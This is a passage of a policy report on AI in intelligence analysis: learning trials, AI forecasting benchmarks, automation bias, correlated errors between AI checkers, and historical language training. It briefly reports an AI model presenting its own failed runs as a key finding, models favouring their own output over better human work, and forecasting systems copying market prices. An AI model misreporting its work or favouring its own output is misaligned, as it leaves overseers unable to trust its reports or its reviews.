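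FutureEd's *From the Field* reports a randomised trial that gave some working teachers an AI teaching assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn than the other teachers' students. Students of teachers who had been weaker before the trial also scored lower on standardised final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the trial and worked on the Turkish one, thinks teachers may have been using AI as a crutch. Because the trial tested only the students, it cannot show whether the teachers' skills changed.

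### Trust in AI and critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people in various professional jobs who used AI tools at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said, for each one, whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made that thinking take more or less effort. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Their work had also shifted from producing material towards checking AI output and fitting it together.

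This pattern is worrying for newcomers, who have good reason to trust the AI more than themselves. But the survey had no comparison group working without AI, and it did not test anyone's reasoning. Confident people may think harder, or they may just rate their own thinking more highly. A person who overlooked a doubtful claim cannot report having overlooked it. Lee and colleagues say that people find it difficult to observe and report their own critical thinking. They also showed respondents examples of critical thinking first, which may have influenced what people counted.

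The experiments differed in how accurately participants judged their own learning. PsyPost reports a significant mismatch in the Turkish trial between what pupils thought they had learned and how they performed. The programmers judged better, since those without AI said they had learned more and were right. Self-reports are therefore worth collecting, but an agency that relied on them alone could easily mistake its new analysts' confidence for skill.

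### Why trials of AI tutors disagree

In 2026 two trials of AI tutors reached opposite results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes were asked to use the Gemini chatbot's tutoring mode in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, and the others continued as usual. Teachers set the goals, pupils worked with the chatbot in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The AI classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, roughly enough to lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Pupils who were already strong gained most.

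Google ran this trial of its own product, although an outside firm designed the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used AI. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the structured lessons around it.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that they randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with access, though this result was less certain statistically. Students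 with access also participated much less in online course activities.

However, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the users alone accounted for the drop of 0.37 standard deviations, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Some of the difference may come from the instructors, since only 30 were randomised.

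The assistant also did little tutoring. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it in the mode that guides students towards an answer. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger university trial, with 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in statistics, data analysis and related subjects. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to start using the tools at once and others to wait at least a term, and compared both groups with their results in earlier terms. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. The tools included practice partners, role-playing exercises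 and coaches that asked questions, and most instructors required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer.

This trial is the best evidence so far that AI can help people learn to work without it. It lasted whole terms and covered many courses, but the researchers could not tell which designs had worked. They also excluded ten class-terms because students might have used AI in the exams, which was sensible but not planned before the trial began.

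The Turkish trial, which compared two designs in the same setting, is the most direct evidence that AI helps learning when it makes people try first and harms it when it hands over answers. Fischer, Rau and Rilke found contrary evidence in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*. They randomly gave 334 university students a textbook alone, an AI tutor only after some independent reading, or the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised exam performance by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. Reading first is different from writing an answer first, but managers should be cautious about assuming that delaying the use of AI always improves learning.

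An AI tutor might also stand in for a busy senior colleague. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring on material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. However, it counted gains as equivalent if they were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, a margin almost as large as the entire gain in Sierra Leone. GRE questions also have published answers, unlike most questions about a foreign leader's intentions.

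### Tests after a delay

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues studied more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils who practised mathematics on a computer platform, some with AI help and some with the platform's ordinary support. They tested the pupils again after a week, because people can do well on a quiz straight after practice and forget the material within a month. The most encouraging results on the later test came from pupils who had AI help and also had to master each step before moving on. Their gains were only marginally significant, and mostly on material they had practised.

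*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews several of these experiments, warns that none of them can replace a delayed test of whether people can check AI output. Checking AI output is the most important skill for an intelligence agency to test. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial followed doctors after withdrawing AI, but they were already qualified. No published trial appears to have trained new professionals with generative AI, taken it away and tested them weeks later.

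### One analyst, two ways of using AI

Suppose a first-year analyst covering Mozambique must turn about 40 reports into a two-page country summary every Friday. AI could write the first draft for the analyst to check and edit, or the analyst could write the draft and have AI criticise it. No experiment has compared these arrangements, so any prediction about how they would affect the analyst is an inference, though some steps in it have more support than others.

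If AI drafts the early summaries, they will probably be better than a new analyst could write alone, since pupils and consultants both performed better while they had AI. But the analyst will probably learn less about Mozambique than by writing them. The results for the Turkish pupils who used the plain chatbot and the programmers who handed over the coding give some support for this, but they cannot show how much less an analyst would learn.

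There is weaker evidence for the prediction that after a year the analyst will struggle to notice when a draft is wrong. The closest evidence is the programmers' poor scores on finding errors, which came from a single hour of work on code. The final step, in which such recruits become senior analysts who cannot check the AI at all, is pure inference because no experiment has followed newcomers for that long.

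The analyst could learn more by questioning the draft, for example by asking why it led with a port strike and left a governor's dismissal to the second page. The two programmers who worked in a similar way got the best scores, but two people are far too few to base a training programme on. An analyst with a deadline may also stop asking questions once the draft reads well.

In the other version, the analyst reads the reports, decides what matters and writes a draft before the AI sees it. The AI then points out that the second paragraph relies on one newspaper, or that a report on fuel prices contradicts the forecast, and the analyst fixes the draft. The first few summaries will probably take longer and be worse, judging by the lower practice scores of pupils without AI.

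The analyst should become more capable of working alone, but this too is an inference, drawn from the Turkish tutoring version and the many courses in Li and colleagues' trial that required an attempt first. Neither tested AI criticism of a finished draft. The inference seems reasonable because the analyst still has to select the evidence and reach a judgment, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

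AI criticism could also hinder learning. An analyst who accepts every correction and resubmits the draft until the AI finds no more errors would be working much like the programmers who repeatedly asked for checks and fixes, who had the lowest quiz scores. The agency might therefore do better to limit the AI to one round of comments and not let it rewrite anything. It would probably also have to require analysts to write the first draft themselves, since the Maryland students almost never asked for feedback on their own work. A senior colleague should still read the summary, because AI comments may not replace the conversations through which Pfaff thinks juniors develop judgment.

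An agency could test the two versions by assigning recruits to them at random. After a year, it would take the AI away for a month, then ask everyone to write a summary unaided and find planted errors in an AI draft. But it would need roughly 175 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the gain at the 19 universities. Britain has a little over 1,700 intelligence analysts, so even a trial across all its agencies might need several years' recruits. With only 20 analysts in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so a finding of no difference would not rule out a smaller one.

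## Whether specialists or a second AI can catch an AI's errors

Keeping analysts' skills up by having them work without AI is expensive. It would hardly be worth the money if specialists judged foreign affairs badly even with practice, or if a second AI could check the first for a few dollars. Good evidence supports both objections, but most of it concerns forecasting, which is only part of a specialist's work.

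### Experts as forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the best-known case against experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 people whose job was to comment or advise on politics and economics. They typically gave the chances that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. They also forecast little better in their own field than outside it, where they knew about as much as an attentive newspaper reader.

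The experts clearly beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so some knowledge did help. But the benefit levelled off early, and after that a person's style of thinking mattered more. Experts who fitted events to one big theory did worst, especially on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. This is a problem for a ministry, because someone who has studied one country for 25 years may well have such a theory about it.

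IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, then ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams answered the same set of about 500 questions about world events. Forecasts were scored by how far their probabilities were from the actual outcomes, and the lowest average score won. In the simplest form of this scoring, a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it does not. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Its combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year. The project called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and most of them were not professional analysts.

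How far these amateurs beat the professionals is disputed. A Washington Post column in 2013 reported that superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and called the usual version of this claim a misconception. The analysts' figure came from an internal prediction market with few participants, while the amateurs' figure came from a better method of combining individual forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. Much of the reported gap may therefore be due to how the forecasts were combined rather than to the forecasters' skill.

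Analysts have also done well when researchers scored their ordinary work. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very good. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, and the forecasts' main fault was underconfidence. However, many of the forecasts were fairly easy, and nobody gave amateurs the same questions.

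The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on topics such as AI, climate and nuclear risk. It found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

A minister who wants a probability should therefore not assume that the country specialist will give the best one. But the specialist may still be necessary, because a good amateur forecasting an election in Kazakhstan reads what people who know the country have written, and so does an AI. No tournament has tested how well either would do if those people stopped writing.

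### AI against the best human forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI systems with its professional forecasters since 2024. It scores a team of the ten best bots against ten professionals on the same questions, with zero meaning a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest figures.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant human win? |
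|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' summer lead was so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Choosing good bots mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. According to Metaculus, the spring round had 297 scored questions, too many for a few lucky guesses to explain these results.

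Results on another benchmark, ForecastBench, are similar. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI scored slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events.

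Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. The institute itself lists the old baseline as a caveat. The company also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, produced forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

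Copying is a serious problem for an intelligence agency, because many of its questions have no market. But copying cannot explain everything, and Good Judgment's other argument, that Metaculus professionals were leading "by a large margin", no longer fits the 2026 results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he thought AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks it is close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system answered one question by reading election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents.

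Nobody knows whether AI will now overtake trained people at geopolitical forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a widely read blog post from July, quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them. They argue that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and that people are already close to that limit. A tie fits their prediction, but it would also occur if AI were still improving and on its way to overtaking people.

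Even if AI only matches superforecasters, it is much cheaper and faster. The blog's author paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, whereas hiring superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. If specialists' main job were to put probabilities on well-defined questions, a ministry could sensibly replace many of them.

### Errors that a forecasting score does not measure

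Every competitor in a forecasting tournament receives the same question, with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer, so someone has already decided what is worth asking. "Will Hamas raid Israeli towns before November 2023?" would have been an excellent question, but the hard part was thinking to ask it. The Israeli analyst V did so when she matched a Hamas exercise to a plan, but she was overruled. A question can also change without anyone deciding to change it, as in the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

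There is little direct evidence on how well AI notices what a user has failed to ask in foreign affairs, and the closest example comes from tax. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a company that supplies training data to AI developers, describes a client who asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that she would qualify for a large tax break on either date. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027 if the sale fell through and she had to start again. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a minister who asks whether a ceasefire will hold until June can likewise get a correct answer that omits an arms shipment due in July.

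A mistranslation is hard to catch by scoring forecasts. Suppose a system translates "ordered" as "received" in a report about missile parts, and the forecast of a test launch rises from 30%, which was right, to 50%. A linguist with the recording could find the error in a minute, but the forecast will look good if the test happens and reasonable if it doesn't. On average, the wrong forecast scores only 0.04 points worse than the right one, and scores vary so much by luck that an agency would need about 165 similar questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

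Planted sources are a different problem because someone is trying to deceive the reader. In 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues ran a different test that year and found a rate of only about 5%. The chatbots in their test tended to cite the network where reliable sources were scarce. Newer models may well resist such material better, but this pattern is worrying for foreign-affairs work because a government most needs its own specialists on countries about which little reliable material exists.

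A specialist may recognise a planted report because it quotes a ministry using a phrase that ministry never uses, or because the supposed witness was in prison at the time. But specialists also fall for forgeries. They have an advantage only when they have information the forger lacked, and an AI with access to the same archives could sometimes have that information too.

A further limit of probabilities, according to de Neufville, himself a forecaster, is that a decision maker also needs to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. He expects AI to become good at explaining this. He may be right, and other tools already attempt parts of the job. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones before it answers. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo by Bokhari, describes IARPA's REASON programme, which aims to point analysts to evidence they have not considered,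 including evidence against their view, and to expose gaps in their reasoning.

AI could in principle notice questions that nobody has asked. To test whether it does, an agency could give 300 old reports, including a mistranslated intercept and a planted document, to specialists, to an AI and to specialists with an AI. It would ask them only what the minister ought to worry about. A score on more specific questions cannot replace this test, because those questions already point to what matters.

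### Whether expertise protects against automation bias

Researchers have begun to study automation bias in security settings, but they have mostly measured people's knowledge of AI rather than their knowledge of a country.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a security scenario. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course that only makes analysts comfortable with the tool could therefore leave them worse off than no course. However, the participants were members of the public with no professional reason to get the answer right.

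*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The West Point group was less susceptible to the bias and had better calibrated views of AI. The study suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the bias. But the academy selects its students carefully, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of their training from differences that existed before they arrived. The paper notes that other groups in the armed forces might do worse.

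Neither study shows whether knowing the subject helps. The best evidence on that comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
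|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were good, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary cases would have seen no reason to pay for experience. When the suggestions were bad, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they were still wrong more than half the time, even though they had the training to read the images.

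If intelligence analysts behave similarly, specialists would catch many errors that a generalist would miss, but having a specialist review an AI draft would be a weak safeguard on its own. No published experiment appears to have tested this with analysts who know a country well. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when they were demonstrably wrong. The essay is about military commanders, and the range is not an estimate for analysts. It recommends exercises in which officers have to contest the machine's advice, which a ministry could adopt cheaply.

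### A second AI as the check

A second AI does not get tired or go on leave, and it can read every source behind a draft. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 statements about a country and 100 are wrong. A second AI checks them all and also errs in 10% of cases. If its errors are unrelated to the first system's, it will miss 10 of the 100. If it repeats half of the first system's errors, it will miss 50, five times as many, even though both systems still have a 10% error rate.

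Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general relation. If the systems err at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part of the formula is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If the AI and its checker each have a 10% error rate, both are wrong in 1% of cases plus 9% times the correlation between their errors. If the checker repeats half of the AI's errors, the correlation is about 0.44.

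Measured correlations are somewhat lower than that. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 publicly downloadable models on true and false claims. The correlation between two models' written answers averaged 0.25. At that level, two systems with 10% error rates would both be wrong about 3.3% of the time, more than three times as often as independent systems would. In the experiment, both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims on which two models agreed were false.

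Buying the second AI from a different company may do little to avoid this. The researchers tested pairs of models using readings from inside them, which were more accurate than the written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of taking the readings, that share rose slightly. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair on the agency's own material is much better than relying on the suppliers' names.

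The best systems of late 2026 would get far fewer such claims wrong than these weaker models did, but their remaining errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that more accurate models made more correlated errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no direct link between them. Adding more checkers also has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

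Some shared errors are easy to expose. An agency can ask both systems whether a general is gaining influence, and separately whether he is losing it. A system that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one, and the agency can see this without knowing which. But if both systems accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look the same as if both systems were right.

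Checking a whole assessment is harder than checking single claims. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An intelligence system could make a similar mistake by treating a gap in collection as evidence that an adversary is inactive.

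Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task in the November round, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a reviewing AI has the same preference, it may approve a draft from its own model and mark down the specialist's objection. The tasks came from one organisation, and none were in intelligence. Models are also improving quickly, and Epoch had to drop a simple chart-making task because AI could now do it.

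### Resolving disagreements

People also share errors, as most of Israeli military intelligence did about Hamas. Nobody appears to have measured how closely country specialists' errors match an AI's, but the formula shows what one could conclude from such a measurement.

A specialist who is wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as either AI, can still catch more of the first AI's errors than a second AI would. If the specialist's errors are unrelated to the first AI's, both will be wrong on about 20 of the 1,000 statements, compared with about 33 for the two AIs. This advantage disappears once the correlation between the specialist's errors and the AI's reaches about 0.1, and reading the AI's draft first would probably raise that correlation. The specialist would also object to 180 correct statements, whereas the second AI would object to about 68.

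Someone then has to settle each objection. If two systems disagree over a Korean verb, a third can break the tie, but it may have been trained on much the same texts. An official who reads no Korean can only count how many systems support each reading, while a linguist can check the recording. Using a second AI for the first round of checking should still reduce the number of statements that need a specialist, perhaps by a lot, and an agency short of linguists should try it.

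It should also send specialists a random sample of the statements on which the systems agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss any error the systems share. At the rates above, about 3.8% of the agreed statements would be wrong, so a specialist who checked 80 of them a week against the original sources would have about three errors to find on average.

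## How long language and regional expertise took to rebuild

An agency needs specialists on staff to check a sample of an AI's statements. If it has let them go, it must train new ones, and governments have done this at very different speeds. During the Second World War, Britain took about five months to teach students of Latin and Greek to read Japanese military messages. Fifteen years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, more than a third of the American diplomats in posts that required Arabic still did not meet the standard.

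### Japanese in a hurry

On the eve of Pearl Harbor, no American newspaper correspondent in Tokyo could read Japanese, according to Mercado's *Deciphering the Rising Sun*, a review of Roger Dingman's history of the US Navy's wartime language officers. The armed forces were not much better off. For thirty years the Navy had sent a few officers to Tokyo for a three-year course. In 1940, as relations with Japan worsened, it decided to teach far more people in a 14-month course in the United States.

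American professors of Japanese doubted that anyone could do it. Commander Albert Hindmarsh, who organised the Navy's Japanese language school, did without most of them and hired bilingual Japanese American doctors, lawyers and teachers, according to the school's archivist in Discover Nikkei's *Enduring Communities*. The school moved from California to Boulder, Colorado, in June 1942, because the government was removing people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and would have interned the teachers. As the school grew, the Navy recruited more teachers from the internment camps. Some came to Colorado under armed guard, according to the City of Boulder's *Boulder's Japanese Language School*. By 1946 the school had employed 177 teachers, 164 of them Japanese American, and about 1,650 students had attended.

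The Navy selected its students carefully, but it would take someone who knew no Japanese if he belonged to Phi Beta Kappa, the honour society for outstanding American students. About 15% of the students had a head start because they had been born and raised in Japan or China, but most began with no Japanese. Students had classes every morning, studied all afternoon and evening, and sat an examination every Saturday.

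Even so, most of the benefit came late. Mercado writes that the graduates had to prove their worth in the first years and became fully effective only in the final campaigns. More than 100 of them served in the battle for Okinawa in the spring of 1945, about four years after the Navy had started its crash programme. The US Army found a quicker source in Japanese Americans who already spoke the language. It turned to them because it had "dishearteningly few" white soldiers who knew Japanese, according to the National Archives' *The Beginnings of the United States Army's Japanese Language Training* (2017).

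Britain began later. The School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London had urged the government to start training people well before the war with Japan, but *Frank Daniels' report on the wartime Japanese courses at SOAS* (Kornicki, 2018) describes these attempts as unsuccessful. When Japan attacked in December 1941, language experts told the codebreakers at Bletchley Park that training a linguist would take at least three years.

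John Tiltman, a senior codebreaker who had taught himself enough Japanese to break a military cipher, thought students could learn the Japanese they needed in six months. According to a biography published by the NSA, he reasoned that they only had to read messages, not speak, and that the messages used a limited and repetitive vocabulary. The first class met in Bedford in February 1942. Its 23 students were mostly classicists from Oxford and Cambridge, who had not yet been given a role in the war. Oswald Tuck, a retired naval officer of 65, taught them from his own dictionaries and finished in a little under five months. By November 1945 the school had run eleven courses for more than 220 people.

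Critics complained that Tuck's graduates could not hold a conversation and would miss subtle shades of meaning. Tiltman generally let these complaints pass, since the course had never aimed to teach either skill. Interrogators, who had to talk to prisoners, needed much longer. Oba writes in *Courses* that SOAS took just over a year to train them. A course in following Japanese radio speech took only 11 weeks. Its instructor, quoted in Mercado's review of Kornicki's *Eavesdropping on the Emperor* (2021), said that after the fifth week students were "either carried away screaming or they're nipponified".

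According to the same review, most of Britain's Eastern Fleet escaped a superior Japanese force at Ceylon in April 1942 because a few linguists had translated an intercepted message in time. The first Bedford class did not finish until June, so the translators must have learned Japanese elsewhere, and a crash course begun after the attack would have been too late to help the fleet.

### Conscripts who learned Russian

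Britain repeated the effort on a larger scale with Russian. Its intelligence chiefs began to worry in 1944 about a "gross shortage" of Russian speakers, but large courses started only in October 1951, after the first Soviet atomic bomb and the outbreak of war in Korea. By then Parliament had extended compulsory military service from 18 months to two years, which gave conscripts time to learn Russian and then use it. The Military Intelligence Museum's *Joint Services Schools for Linguists* gives the fullest account of these courses.

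At first the schools took in 300 to 360 men three times a year. Most became translators and monitored Soviet military radio traffic, mainly from West Germany. The best trained as interpreters, spending a year at university in Cambridge or London and about five months on military Russian, according to the Royal Navy Research Archive. The planners wanted about 4,100 linguists by 1954. Treasury cuts slowed them down, but by 1960 the schools had probably taught about 4,200. An earlier history put the figure above 5,000.

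The drop-out rate was probably below 5% for translators and no more than 10% for interpreters, although one early London course lost 17 of its 60 men. The museum credits good selection, keen students, gifted teachers and the leadership of Elizabeth Hill, a Cambridge professor who knew where to find Russian exiles. Many of the exiles were out of work and accepted poor pay. They took half the teaching time, in groups of eight or nine, and were not supposed to speak English in class. The students also had a reason to work hard, since those who failed went back to their units, where many expected to waste two years.

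| School | Length of course | People taught | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy Japanese school, 1941–46 | 14 months | About 1,650 attended | Translation, codebreaking and interrogation |
| Bedford, 1942–45 | 5 to 6 months | More than 220 | Reading military messages |
| Joint Services School for Linguists, 1951–60 | About 17 months for interpreters | About 4,200, including translators | Monitoring Soviet radio and interpreting |

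A foreign ministry today would struggle to copy these schools. It cannot conscript its country's best language students or count on a supply of educated exiles who need work. Israel can conscript such students, and fills 25-week courses with recruits who have not yet begun their service. The wartime schools also trained people for a narrower job than an analyst's. Tuck's course at Bedford prepared graduates to tell the Navy where a convoy was heading, but not to judge whether Japan's cabinet would surrender.

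Some graduates learned to make such judgments later, over whole careers. At least 20 graduates of the US Navy school worked for the CIA or its predecessors, about 60 worked for the State Department or its agencies, and six became ambassadors. The schools also produced teachers, who did more for long-term expertise than the translations did. Some graduates took up university posts and taught the next generation. At Bedford, Tuck's ablest students were helping him teach within months, and one of them became Cambridge's first lecturer in Japanese.

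### The China specialists and Vietnam

The State Department lost its leading China specialists much faster than it had trained them. John Service and John Paton Davies were missionaries' sons who had grown up in China. During the Second World War both got to know the Chinese Communist leaders and reported that the Communists were likely to prevail. Washington supported the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, but Davies wrote in November 1944 that "China's destiny is not Chiang's but theirs".

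After the Communist victory in 1949, Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies accused these diplomats of helping the Communists. The State Department dismissed Service in December 1951. Edmund Clubb, the last American consul general in Beijing, left in 1952 after a long security investigation, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles forced out John Carter Vincent in 1953 and Davies in 1954. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the department had broken its own rules in dismissing Service. He returned, but the department kept him away from China policy.

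Robert McNamara, defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, argued in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995) that the absence of these men contributed to the disaster, because without their advice he and his colleagues badly misread China's aims. The journalist David Halberstam had made a similar case in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). American leaders saw North Vietnam largely as a tool of Chinese expansion. A good specialist could have told them that the Vietnamese had resisted Chinese rule for centuries. The two countries went to war in 1979. The dismissals may also have taught younger diplomats that an accurate but unwelcome report could end a career.

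There are strong objections to this. The dismissed men knew China much better than Vietnam, and they made mistakes about China too. Davies later admitted underestimating how seriously the Communists took their ideology. The government also had people who understood Vietnam. Paul Kattenburg, a State Department official who had worked on the country for a decade, suggested to senior officials in August 1963 that the United States consider leaving. They rejected the idea, and he soon lost his influence.

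Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts went further in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), arguing that presidents generally received pessimistic forecasts and escalated anyway because they believed they must not lose. McNamara is also a questionable source on the importance of experts, since in 1963 he had objected to INR's accurate report on the war. His claim is convincing as an explanation of why Washington misjudged China, but much less so as an explanation of the war.

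The State Department could train new Chinese speakers faster than it could replace experience in China. It taught Chinese at a school in Taichung, Taiwan, and one student there, Chas Freeman, interpreted for President Nixon in Beijing in 1972, seven years after joining the Foreign Service. But American diplomats could not work in Beijing again until 1973, more than two decades after the last had left. Until then, the new specialists studied mainland China from Taiwan and Hong Kong and through newspapers.

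Universities took longer still. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for graduate fellowships and for university centres to teach neglected languages and study the regions where people spoke them. A student who won one of the first fellowships in 1959 and spent seven years on a doctorate would have finished in 1966, a year after American ground troops went to Vietnam. In its early decades the programme could draw on scholars whom the wartime schools had trained. It was a good investment, but it could not have helped in time for that war.

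### American languages after September 2001

The joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees reported in December 2002 that the agencies had not been ready to translate the terrorism intelligence they collected. They had backlogs, too few linguists, and a readiness level of only 30% in the languages most important for counterterrorism. In the best-known example, the National Security Agency intercepted two messages on 10 September 2001 and translated them on 12 September. One said, in effect, that the next day was "zero hour". Neither named a place or a method, so a same-day translation would probably not have prevented the attacks.

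The FBI increased its number of linguists from 883 in 2001 to 1,214 in April 2004, but in September 2004 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the bureau still had about 120,000 hours of unreviewed terrorism-related recordings. A linguist who listened for six hours a day, 220 days a year, would get through 1,320 hours a year and need about 90 years to finish. Machine transcription and translation would help greatly with a backlog of that size, even if a linguist then had to check the most important passages.

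The State Department's shortage is easier to track because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, measured it repeatedly. The department was already short of staff when the crisis began. GAO's *Targets for Hiring, Filling Vacancies Overseas Being Met* reports that it lost more staff than it hired during the 1990s and still had gaps in the hardest languages after hiring recovered. Government Executive's *GAO says State Department needs to revisit hardship pay* (2009) reports that 29% of staff in jobs that required a foreign language did not meet the standard in 2005. GAO found that the figure was 60% in Sana'a, the capital of Yemen.

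GAO's *Comprehensive Plan Needed to Address Persistent Foreign Language Shortfalls* (2009) put the overall figure at 31% in October 2008. It had fallen to 23% by September 2016, according to GAO's *Foreign Language Proficiency Has Improved, but Efforts to Reduce Gaps Need Evaluation* (2017). The 2008 figures for individual languages come from a news report, *GAO report finds US State Department language skills dangerously lacking*.

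| Officers below the required standard | October 2008 | September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All language posts | 31% | 23% |
| Arabic | 43% | 36% |
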